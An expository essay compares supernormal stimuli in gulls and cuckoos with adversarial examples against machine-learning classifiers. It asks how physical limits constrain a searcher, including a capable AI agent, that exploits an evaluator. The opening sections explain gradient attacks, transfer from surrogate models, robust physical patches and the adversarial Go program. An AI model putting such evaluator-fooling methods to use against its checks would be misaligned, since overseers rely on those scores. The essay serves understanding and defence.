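# Supernormal stimuli, mimicry and illusions: how physically limited processes exploit evolved judgement

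## What it means to exploit an evaluator, and what physical limits change

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural one does. In the best-known cases, birds preferred a painted dummy to the real object. Mimicry has a similar effect but arises through natural selection. A cuckoo's egg resembles its host's eggs because selection favoured a resemblance that misleads the host. Optical illusions, foods engineered to be hard to stop eating, and images computed to mislead people are comparable. In each case, an animal or person relies on a cue that usually tracks something important, such as nourishment, a mate or offspring, and something else supplies the cue.

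Machine-learning researchers found the same pattern in the 2010s, when they showed that a program could change an image classifier's label for a photograph by adjusting the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a program sets every number the classifier receives. Cuckoos, orchids and food companies don't have this control, because they have to work with eggshell, petals and flavourings, in changing light, on animals that may learn. The question connecting these cases is how much such constraints hamper an exploiter, and how much they would hamper a capable AI agent that also had to act through the physical world.

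### Scores and what they stand for

A spam filter is an evaluator that can be exploited. It scores each message on its words, links and sender, and the score decides whether the message reaches the inbox. The recipient cares whether the message is worth reading. The score is usually a good guide to that, but a spammer can get a good score for an unwanted advertisement by writing it in the vocabulary of an office memo.

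The filter is an *evaluator*, a term that covers any system that scores or classifies an input and so steers behaviour: a wasp's mate detector, human taste, a learned model that rates possible actions. The disguised advertisement is an *exploit*, an input that gets a high score although it lacks what the score normally indicates. In symbols, let x be an input, v(x) the score that the evaluator gives it, and u(x) its worth in the respect that matters. The searcher's problem is then

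maximise v(x) over all x in R,

where R is the *reachable set*, all the inputs that this particular searcher can actually bring about. The quantity u appears nowhere in the search. If every way of raising v within R also raises u, the search turns up good messages and nobody has cause to complain. An exploit requires a point in R where v is high and u is low, and also a searcher able to find that point. These are separate conditions, and physical limits may bear on either.

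*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), which concerns whether people can change an automated decision through the actions available to them, formally defines the reachable set. If A(x) is the set of actions available from a starting point x, then the reachable set R consists of every x + a with a in A(x). A spammer's reachable set depends on what the spammer is trying to send. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish a spammer who has to get one particular message through from one who is content to get any message through, and the second has more to choose from.

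Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" for an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. An orchid has no intentions, so the definition of an exploit doesn't require intent. The rest of their view applies well here. They point out that camouflage and disguise mislead human judges, that hand-written rules can fail in the same way as learned ones, and that all of this falls under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

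### When the searcher controls every input

An input-space attacker is a searcher that can set the evaluator's raw input directly. In security research, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes the same distinction in different terms. It separates attacks that alter the numbers fed to a model from attacks that alter the object those numbers describe, such as a PDF file or a phone app.

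Finding an image that a neural network misjudges takes little search when every pixel can be set directly. Training a network involves calculating which way to move each parameter to shrink the error. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the same calculation can be run on the pixels with the parameters held fixed, and it then gives the direction to nudge each pixel to increase the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) does this in a single step by adding ε · sign(∇J) to the image x, where ∇J is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels and ε is the most that any pixel may change. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. People can still read such digits easily. On a photograph, a change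 of 0.007 per pixel was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also stress an earlier finding by Szegedy and others that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. This is an example of *transfer*, in which an exploit designed for one evaluator also works on another. Transfer lets an attacker develop an exploit on a *surrogate model* they can inspect, then use it against a target they can't.

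Researchers still disagree about why adversarial inputs exist. Overfitting does not easily explain why the same inputs fool different networks, since unrelated accidents of training should not produce the same mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts another explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, in which classifiers pick up patterns that do predict the label but that people never notice. It also describes an experiment with points on two concentric spheres, in which a network made no errors on 10 million random tests although misclassified points existed. Whichever explanation is correct, the essay's lesson is that a function that is nearly always right on natural inputs may be a poor target for a very large search.

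The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error on their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 hardened models published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust of them labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range. The average hardened model in that group labels only 53% correctly under attack. The best unhardened model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images. So the defence works in part, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kind of change that the test allows.

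### A worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of these failures makes it easy to calculate the effect of limited control. Suppose an evaluator adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, and an image is 50 points short of the threshold for another category. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together they add 100, twice what the attacker needs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by about 1, so ordinary noise almost never produces such an input, although a deliberate search finds one immediately.

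If the searcher controls only 1,000 of the inputs, the same nudge of 0.01 gains 10, and the attempt fails. If each of the 1,000 can move by 0.1, the gain is 100 again. In general, moving k inputs by ε each gains kε, so a searcher with fewer inputs can compensate with larger changes.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether real networks behave like this by letting a standard attack alter only a random subset of the input. They varied the size of the subset and the size of the permitted change. When they capped the change to each pixel, success depended almost entirely on the product of these two sizes, as the sum above predicts, and fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input. When they capped the overall length of the change, success depended on that cap multiplied by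 the square root of the share controlled. An attacker controlling a hundredth of the input therefore needed only ten times the permitted change to do as well as one controlling all of it. A well-chosen subset could do better than these random ones.

Physical limits restrict how much a searcher can gain by changing an evaluator's inputs. Suppose the evaluator adds up its inputs with weights of 1 or −1. If the searcher controls 40 inputs and can move each by at most 1, the gain never exceeds 40 and cannot cross a margin of 50. Larger changes are also easier to notice, and *CaFA* (2025) adds that changing many features, or a few by a lot, can raise the cost of making the object. A physical action also seldom moves one input alone. Somebody who can only turn up the lamp raises all 10,000 inputs by the same amount, and if half the weights are negative, the gain is zero. The searcher therefore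 needs actions that push the inputs in a direction to which the evaluator is sensitive.

A process can exploit an evaluator with only a few well-placed controls. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two hardened classifiers confidently gave different answers. Instead of individual pixels, the search varied the 130 numbers that steer an image generator, a program that had learned to produce pictures resembling photographs. It proposed 22 candidates at a time and shifted towards the better ones for at most 500 rounds, using the classifiers' probabilities but no knowledge of their internals. It produced 1,008 such pictures.

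Sixty people then chose between the two labels for these pictures. The classifiers matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The first range is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because two classifiers that give opposite answers must average 50%. Seventeen other hardened classifiers that were not used in the search provide a fairer measure. They agreed with people on 67.3% of judgements, while one person agreed with another on 81.3%. Even a search restricted to image-like pictures and guided only by scores found many cases where classifiers and people disagree.

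### What the physical world adds

All those pictures were still given to the classifiers directly as files. A *physically constrained searcher* can reach the evaluator only through things it can grow, build, say or do, and it must also meet other demands.

A physically limited process must be able to produce the signal with the resources it has. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) traces failures of computer-designed patterns to printers that do not reproduce the designed colours accurately and cameras that record different values each time. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, therefore designed their decals within the limits set by one measured printer's inks, the size of the surface, and the loss of fine detail with distance. Compared with an idealised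 set of colours, the real inks raised the decals' success rate against some models and lowered it against others. A printed test then detected no transfer from the simulation, but it was too small to rule out success rates up to 13.3%, a range that includes the simulated rate of 12.1%.

The signal must also still work when it reaches the evaluator. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise among the things that disturb it. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues reported that ordinary adversarial images often stop working after a slight change of angle. To prevent this, they optimised the average result over many random angles, distances, light levels and colour errors. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed this way and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a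 rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. Optimising over a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Athalye and colleagues also had complete access to the classifier, which did not change while they worked.

Few searchers in the world have such access, and most have to find the exploit from limited feedback. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, grades access in three steps: general knowledge of how the target works (black box), the ability to query it (grey box), and full sight of its workings (white box). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested black-box attacks on four commercial car models, using published methods for hiding road signs from cameras and patterns developed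 on public surrogate models. Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, where the original papers had reported 51.6% on average. One likely reason is that the cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it, so a pattern has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible. The other two combinations worked every time, so the commercial systems did have weaknesses, but the surrogates were a poor guide to where they were.

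By contrast, FAR.AI's own work on the board game Go trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won 97% of its games after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It could influence KataGo only by placing stones according to the rules, but it could play as many training games as its developers chose to run, and the resulting strategy transferred to two other strong programs. The narrow channel gave KataGo little protection. Plentiful feedback may often matter more than a wide channel, although a board game differs from a road in too many ways for two cases to prove it.

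### Four questions to put to each case

Gilmer and colleagues ask of any attack what the attacker is after, what the attacker knows, which actions are open, who moves first and whether the game repeats. With a little rewording, their list serves for a cuckoo as well as for a computer program:

1. Who or what searches?
2. Through which channel does the searcher reach the evaluator?
3. What feedback does the searcher get?
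4. Can the target adapt?

The searcher may be a person, an optimising program or natural selection, which has no aim but retains the variants that leave more offspring. The channel, such as eggshell pigment for a cuckoo or sugar and salt for a food company, determines which stimuli the searcher can produce. Feedback ranges from a full gradient, through sales figures, to only whether a nestling lived or died, and it largely determines how many trials the search will take.

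Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who moves second has a considerable advantage, because an attacker who keeps using one method produces recognisable inputs that the defender can collect and learn from. Spam filters improve in this way by learning from the messages that users report. The advantage disappears when the attacker designs each new input against the current defence. The counterpart among animals is a *coevolutionary arms race*, in which better deception and better detection select for each other. It can start only if mistakes harm the deceived animal and the deceiver keeps coming back. An experimenter's cardboard bill meets neither condition, because a gull chick that pecks at it loses only a few seconds and the species will probably never meet it again.

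## Gull chicks, giant eggs and Tinbergen's supernormal stimuli

A herring gull chick gets its first meals by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot on the lower half. The pecks prompt the parent to bring up food. Chicks straight from an incubator peck at suitable objects before they have met a gull or eaten anything, so the rule they follow must be largely inherited. The chick's judgement is convenient to study because an observer can measure it by counting pecks.

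Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who helped to found ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions, thought that inherited responses like this one depend on a few cues and almost nothing else about an object. He gathered the evidence in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). Robins defending a territory attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly, the sign of a female full of eggs, but showed little interest in a real dead fish with a flat belly.

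The cues also add up. A male grayling butterfly chases a model more often if it is dark, flutters or passes close by, and improving one cue makes up for a fault in another. Tinbergen compared the process to a reservoir that every cue flows into, where the level alone determines how strongly the animal responds. The evaluator in the previous section's worked example added up weighted inputs in much the same way.

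### The striped rod

In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published their experiments on newly hatched herring gulls. They showed the chicks slightly different models of an adult's head and compared the pecking. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which hardly resembled a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, measured the effect in a close relative of the herring gull on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. Three of the experiments compared the rod with a plain card cut-out of an adult's head. The table gives the mean number of pecks in 30 seconds.

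| What else the chicks saw | Chicks | Card head | Striped rod | Rod ÷ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 1.27 |
| Heads with one of the rod's features | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 2.01 |
| Heads with three of the rod's features | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 1.09 |

The rod drew more pecks than the card head each time, but the last difference could easily be chance. Most of the variation comes from the head, which ranged from 10.4 to 20.1 pecks, while the rod stayed between 20.9 and 22.0. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once a model has enough of the rod's features. That may be why the altered heads in the third experiment drew so many pecks, but it doesn't explain the plain head's score, because the plain head had none of those features.

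Tinbergen's 1948 article offers another possible reason. He warned that a strong model leaves an animal excited for a while, so the animal responds more to a weak model shown too soon afterwards than it otherwise would. In the third experiment, the plain head was tested in the same series as five strong models. Ross-Smith gave the chicks fairly long rests between trials, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

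Tinbergen also advised experimenters to compare their dummies with the living animal. A card head on a stick neither calls nor holds food, so the rod's 27% lead over it doesn't establish that a chick would prefer the rod to its parent.

### The colour data

Besides the rod result, textbooks usually report that herring gull chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours. An earlier experiment had given good reason to expect this. According to Tinbergen's 1948 account, the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered two chicks a pair of stuffed gull heads. They pecked 66 times at the head with its red spot and 26 times at the one whose spot he had painted yellow. Tinbergen then ran his own test with cardboard heads whose spots differed in colour and position.

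ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, went back to the original figures. In the version that Tinbergen published in a Dutch magazine in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-spotted head more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to compensate.

The adjustment is sensible because chicks lose interest in a model that never feeds them. In an invented example, a chick pecks a red spot 10 times at first sight and a black spot 9 times, and the number of pecks falls by a fifth with each repeat. Four showings of red give 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1 pecks, an average of 7.4. Two showings of black give 9 and 7.2, an average of 8.1. Black has the higher average although the chick prefers red. But a correction requires a figure for the decline, and anyone who already expects red to score higher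 can find a figure that gives that result.

In later accounts, Tinbergen described an experiment in which he had shown every head equally often, but he never carried out that experiment. These accounts left out a correction that readers could have questioned. In an essay from the same year, ten Cate traces how each retelling moved further from the data sheets that Tinbergen had left in Leiden. He connects the drift with "expectancy biases", the tendency of researchers to see what they expect. Machteld, a former doctoral student of his, reproduces the essay's abstract on a blog.

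ten Cate and colleagues then ran both experiments with replicas of the original heads. With red shown more often than the rest, it again failed to come first, and interest in it fell disproportionately. When the team showed all the heads equally often, red came first and the order of the others did not change. So Tinbergen was right about the chicks, and misleading about how he knew. The replication concerned the colour of the spot, however, and the evidence for the striped rod has to come from elsewhere.

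Red also suits handmade models because its appeal to chicks depends little on brightness, so the maker needs to control the light much less than with other colours. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. Whatever the brightness of the red panel, chicks chose it over green in 69% to 81% of trials in one experiment and in roughly 61% to 67% in a second. The appeal of green and white depended heavily on how bright they were.

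### Why the rod appeals

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a chick first sees it, crouching underneath. From there the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the head seen from below. It drew 16.2 pecks, against 17.1 for the side view, so the angle didn't increase pecking. The chicks did aim better at it, with 10.9% of pecks missing the spot instead of 19.4%. But the theory ties the preference to the first feed, and Ross-Smith found that pecking at the rod increased with age over the first two days. The theory also doesn't explain the white rings, or why chicks of gull species without a red spot respond to rods too.

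The rings matter most. Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the card head one at a time. Doubling the length of the bill raised the score from 10.4 to 11.1, and thinning it made no difference. A red bill raised the score to 13.9, though that gain was not statistically significant, and three white stripes raised it to 17.1. In a separate experiment, a head with a long, thin, red bill and no stripes scored 14.0, clearly below the ordinary head's 20.1. On this evidence, the exaggerated parts of the rod have little effect on lesser black-backed gulls, and the most effective part has no counterpart on the parent, although people usually describe the rod as an exaggerated bill.

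Ross-Smith favours the explanation that the rod resembles food. In the first week, gulls bring their chicks soft prey such as worms and small fish, and on Flat Holm this includes ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. In feeding tests, chicks favoured items that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. Ross-Smith also cites a 1981 experiment by Conover and Miller, in which chicks called to model heads but pecked at rods almost in silence, as though the rods were food. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, similarly concluded that tern chicks are specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects on the beak, although they attributed the effect of some other cues, such as movement, to the general working of the eye.

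The food theory does not easily explain why chicks showed no general preference for a fully striped model over one with three stripes, since a worm has segments all the way along. Ross-Smith replies that regurgitated prey arrives in a lump, where only a few segments show. That is possible, but the theory did not predict it. The alternative, which Ross-Smith takes from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, is that the rod happens to excite the chick's visual system and that the preference was not selected for. The experiments could not rule this out. If the food theory is right, the rod works more as a passable dummy worm than as an improved bill, and chicks that preferred it to the head were choosing between two different things they had reason to peck.

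In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman tested how far the findings carry over to laughing gulls. In June 1959 he showed chicks in North Carolina flat cardboard heads for a minute each, using three series of five models with nine or ten chicks per series. The long, thin bill that herring gull chicks had pecked more than a normal one averaged 20.7 pecks, against 26.8 for the normal bill, a difference that was not significant. A short bill or a rounded tip reduced the score to about 10. Accurate details increased pecking more than exaggeration did. A head with an eye and realistic bill markings averaged 23.3 pecks, the plain standard head 15.2, and a detailed herring gull head 5.9.

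The samples were small and Hailman called the species differences tentative, partly because the studies used chicks of different ages. He also left out chicks that showed no interest. Still, his results suggest that an exploit that works on one gull species may not work on a related one, even though chicks of both species use a parent's bill to find food.

### Oversized eggs

The other famous example is a bird trying to sit on an egg that is much too large. Tinbergen's 1948 article reports that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will incubate all sorts of rounded objects, whose size and colour can vary within very wide limits. For herring gulls, the shape of the egg mattered, but blue, yellow, black and white eggs did equally well.

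Red eggs were the exception, because the gulls threw every red object out of the nest. Given a wooden egg of normal shape painted bright red, a gull began to sit, got up to peck at it, and began to sit again. If it managed to settle, the feel of the egg kept it there. The egg's shape and colour triggered conflicting responses. Anyone designing an exploit for a whole animal has this difficulty, since a feature that produces the intended response from one evaluator may trigger a conflicting response from another.

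The usual source for the claim that birds may prefer an odd egg, rather than merely accept it, is Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*. It reported that oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, chose an artificial egg far larger than their own. Ross-Smith's list of such studies cites only that book for the oystercatcher, but for the herring gull it also cites a 1982 study by Baerends and Drent. The details of the story vary between accounts. *Summary Classic Ethology*, an introductory psychology text, links the giant egg to Konrad Lorenz and the greylag goose.

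Tinbergen warned that an animal choosing between two dummies often reacts to whichever it sees first, so the oystercatcher may have chosen the giant egg because it was easier to see. There is no particular reason to think the oystercatcher result is false, but there is much less evidence for it than its fame suggests, and less than for the rod experiment.

### Responses that peak outside the natural range

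An animal can evolve to like something better than the thing it needs because selection can only correct mistakes that animals actually make. If no oystercatcher ever finds a giant egg in its nest, the birds that would prefer one leave as many offspring as the birds that wouldn't. In the terms of the previous section, selection ties the score v(x) to the worth u(x) only for inputs that the animal's ancestors met. For other inputs, the score depends on whatever the nervous system happens to do.

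Research on learning offers a simple model of how supernormal stimuli might work. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, but less strongly the more they differ from it. A graph of this decline is called a *generalisation gradient*. If the animal has also learned that a second stimulus brings no reward, its reluctance to respond spreads to similar stimuli in the same way. The result is *peak shift*, in which the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus displaced from the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

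Suppose that a bird gets a reward for choosing objects of size 10 and none for choosing objects of size 8. Let its attraction follow exp(−(x − 10)²/8), which equals 1 at size 10 and falls away on both sides. Let its reluctance have the same shape, centred on 8 and 0.6 times as strong. The response is then

v(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8).

| Size x | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10.7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
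|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response v(x) | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The response peaks near 10.7, although no object of that size has ever brought a reward. Moving from 10 to 10.7 reduces attraction only a little, because the attraction curve is almost flat near its top, and reduces reluctance more, because that curve is still falling steeply. With a reluctance of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the peak moves to about 11.0 and is 30% higher than the response at 10.

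In the model, the exploit also works only over a limited range of sizes. In the first case, only sizes between 10 and about 11.4 draw a stronger response than the rewarded size, and an object of size 13 gets less than half the response. Ross-Smith likewise notes that real animals' preferences are directional but not necessarily open-ended. The chicks on Flat Holm pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick, and less at rods of 1 mm or 12 mm.

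Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, applied this reasoning to inherited responses, with natural selection taking the place of training. A nesting bird might waste time on pebbles smaller than its eggs, so selection would shift the response away from small objects. If birds never encounter oversized egg-shaped objects, nothing selects against preferring them, and the peak response can shift to sizes larger than the real egg. Ross-Smith reports that Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) regard peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same. Others place them on a continuum according to how much the response depends on experience.

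Some preferences are so far from ordinary experience that only a test would reveal them. Male túngara frogs, which live in Central America, add an extra note to their mating call. According to work that Ross-Smith cites, females of a related species prefer calls with that note, although their own males never produce it. Least auklets are small seabirds without crests, but females prefer males that experimenters have given a crest.

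These cases fit the striped rod better than the peak-shift curve does. Peak shift can explain a stronger response to more of a familiar quality, such as a redder bill or a larger egg. White rings are not more of any quality of a herring gull's bill, unless the relevant quality is contrast, as Tinbergen and Perdeck supposed. The general explanation, that selection never tested the response to such an object, covers both kinds of case, but it allows almost any preference outside the natural range and predicts hardly any in particular.

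### A small search

The researchers found the rod with very little equipment. Tinbergen and Perdeck used models and paint, and counted pecks. Hailman used thirteen different heads across three series, and Ross-Smith made rods from knitting needles. None of them knew anything about the wiring of a chick's brain. They got about one number a minute from their experiments, whereas gradient attacks on image classifiers calculated which way to change every pixel.

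That was enough with the chicks because they gave every model some response, so a slightly better model drew slightly more pecks and the experimenter knew which way to change the model. The cues also add up, so the experimenter could test each one separately and combine the best settings without trying every combination. In Ross-Smith's second experiment, the separate gains from length, thinness, redness and stripes total about 11 pecks, and the complete rod gained 10.5. Ten features with five settings each give almost 10 million possible models, but testing one change at a time takes only 41 models.

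The experimenters began their search with a real gull's head, which already scored well, and guessed sensibly which features to vary. Tinbergen described this sort of intuition as indispensable. Starting from arbitrary objects would have taken far more trials.

### What the chicks lost

Hailman's chicks lost only the few minutes they spent with his models before going back to the nest. Their interest also faded on its own, as the colour experiment had shown. Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked less at the third model in a session than at the first, even though the models differed, and took this to mean that they were getting used to the whole situation. Ross-Smith's other tests showed that chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience.

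In many animals, a false cue triggers only the first step of a longer sequence. Tinbergen describes a honeybee-hunting wasp that will hover in front of any insect of about the right size, or even a stick on a moving thread, but leaps only if the object smells of bee. When Tinbergen's experimenters gave sticks that smell, the wasps seized them but did not sting, probably because stinging requires a further cue from touch. A complete deception needs a convincing feature for each step, so it is harder to build than the rod used with gull chicks.

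A living thing could keep such an exploit going only under two conditions. The maker must gain more from the signal than it loses by producing it, and the target must not benefit from becoming fussier. If the target meets the false signal with probability p and loses L each time, and a stricter rule would make it lose C by wrongly rejecting eggs or parents, selection favours the stricter rule only when pL is greater than C. For oystercatchers and giant eggs, p is practically zero, so selection would not favour a stricter rule.

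Gull parents would gain little from a striped bill. They already want to feed their chicks, and Ross-Smith thinks that overexcited chicks would waste energy and might be slow to turn from the bill to the food. The razorbill, a relative of the gulls, has a white stripe on its bill, so stripes can evolve. But the red of a gull's spot comes from pigments in its diet and also signals the bird's condition to a mate, which white stripes might not do.

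Even when an animal would benefit from exaggerating a signal, the burden of producing and carrying it limits the exaggeration. Female widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, but a male would have to grow the extra feathers himself and fly with them. Barrett (2010) therefore notes in *Supernormal Stimuli* that animals encounter such stimuli mostly when experimenters build them. The main natural exceptions are parasites such as the cuckoo chick, which benefits greatly from exaggerated begging. People make their own supernormal stimuli, and sell one another foods with more concentrated tastes than any fruit.

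## Cuckoo chicks that are fed like a whole brood

The female common cuckoo lays each egg in the nest of a smaller species, the host, which raises the chick. In the English fens, the host is often the reed warbler. A few hours after hatching, while naked and blind, the cuckoo chick pushes any host eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves, as it grows to six times their weight (Davies, 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*).

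A young cuckoo removes its competitors by emptying the nest, but then it has to beg alone for about as much food as a whole brood of warblers needs. Parent birds judge how much food to bring from the begging they see and hear, and one chick's begging normally means that only one chick needs food. Experiments in the 1990s suggested that the cuckoo gets enough because of its voice. An older explanation was that its great size or bright red mouth acted as a supernormal stimulus that no parent could resist.

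### Size and sound

To test the size explanation, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick (*Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*). The warblers brought it clearly less food than they brought a lone cuckoo, and about as much as they brought one warbler chick.

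The chicks' calls differed much more than their sizes did:

| In the nest | Begging calls per second | Food from the warblers |
|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 | Little |
| A brood of reed warblers | 3.6 | A full brood's ration |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | About 1 | About as much as one warbler chick |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 | About as much as a warbler brood |

Each cuckoo call resembles the call of a single warbler chick, but the calls come so fast that one cuckoo sounds to humans like a whole brood. The team placed a loudspeaker by warbler nests that held a lone blackbird or thrush chick and played the calls of either a cuckoo or a warbler brood. With either recording, the warblers raised their feeding to the rate that a cuckoo gets.

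To test whether any noise near the nest would have this effect, the team also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of a brood or a cuckoo chick increased feeding there too, but the calls of a single warbler chick did not.

### Making up for a single mouth

Warbler parents also respond to the brightly coloured open mouths, or *gapes*, of their begging nestlings. In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that parents use both gapes and calls to set their feeding rate, and that the two signals together indicate the chicks' need better than either alone. A lone cuckoo has a large gape, but its area is smaller than that of a brood's gapes combined. The cuckoo gets as much food as a brood only because its calls compensate for the smaller gape area.

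A hypothetical feeding rule shows why copying the sound of a brood would not be enough. Suppose parents make 3 feeding visits an hour for each warbler-sized gape they see, plus 3 for each call per second, and a cuckoo's gape counts as two warbler gapes.

- A brood of four earns 3 × 4 + 3 × 3.6 = 22.8 visits.
- A cuckoo that calls exactly as fast as the brood earns 3 × 2 + 3 × 3.6 = 16.8.
- A cuckoo calling 5.6 times per second earns 3 × 2 + 3 × 5.6 = 22.8.

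The cuckoo therefore has to call faster than the brood it replaces. This may be why the same three researchers who wrote in 1998 of calls that "mimic a brood" concluded a year later that the cuckoo succeeds by tuning into its hosts' predispositions rather than by mimicry. The playback result fits the later view less well, since a thrush chick with one gape and a recording of a brood's calls did as well as a cuckoo. But the thrush's own calls would have added to the recording, and under the invented rule this leaves a shortfall of only about 13%, which a field experiment could miss.

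The real relationship between chicks' need and parents' feeding is hard to write as a single equation. Kilner's team had one equation for how a chick's need affects its begging and another for how begging affects the parents' feeding. They hoped to combine the two to test whether parents supply exactly what chicks demand. When Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, asked Rebecca Kilner whether anyone could now do this, she answered that the equations are in different units and she saw no way round it.

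### How far the cuckoo exaggerates

Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found only mixed evidence that cuckoo chicks demand as much food as their foster parents can deliver, as might be expected of chicks unrelated to them. Cuckoos got more food than warbler broods relative to one measure of need but not another. They grew about as fast as a brood of four warblers and more slowly than a blackbird chick, so a large appetite alone doesn't explain their rapid calling. Their begging rose and fell with hunger, so they didn't seem to be calling to stop their hosts rejecting them.

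The cuckoo's call is exaggerated, but the warblers' response to it is ordinary. They give the cuckoo roughly the same score v as their own brood, although its worth u to them is zero. The striped rod drew more pecks than the model gull's head, but a false signal doesn't have to outscore the real one if an ordinary score is enough for the deceiver's purpose.

A cuckoo chick also has a reason to imitate several chicks instead of one exceptional chick. A single warbler chick can use only so much food, and parents gain nothing by bringing more, so selection should limit how much they bring to one chick, however hard it begs, and set a higher limit for four.

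Warbler chicks could in principle cheat their parents with the same calls, but they would gain less. If one chick in a brood of four called faster and brought in 8 extra feeds, it could expect only about 2 of them, though it alone would bear the burden of the extra calling. A lone cuckoo would get all 8. Because nestmates share the feeds they attract, a smaller parasite can benefit from having company. Kilner told Sridhar of later field experiments in which host chicks helped a chick of the cowbird, an American parasite that often leaves its nestmates alive, attract more food from the parents. The common cuckoo is much larger than its hosts and would probably starve if it had to share the food.

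### A false mouth on each wing

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, studied in the nests of the red-flanked bluetail, also evicts its nestmates and has only one mouth. Its display adds false mouths rather than extra sound. The chick has a patch of bare yellow skin on the bend of each wing. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition by hosts* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes the patch as very similar in colour to the chick's gape. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) reports that the chick displays a patch as the parents arrive with food, so that they seem to face more than one begging nestling.

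To test this, the researchers covered the patches with black paint, and the parents brought less food. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, which reported the experiment, adds that the patches don't look much like open mouths, but the hosts probably can't tell the difference in a dark nest. If so, poor light helps the chick by hiding how crude its signal is, whereas the computer-designed patterns described earlier tended to fail when the lighting changed.

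The paint test shows that the patch increases feeding. It is weaker evidence that the parents count the patch as a mouth, because black paint also removes a bright yellow area that might prompt feeding just by being conspicuous. Adding a patch of another colour or shape would help separate the two explanations.

### The dispute over the red gape

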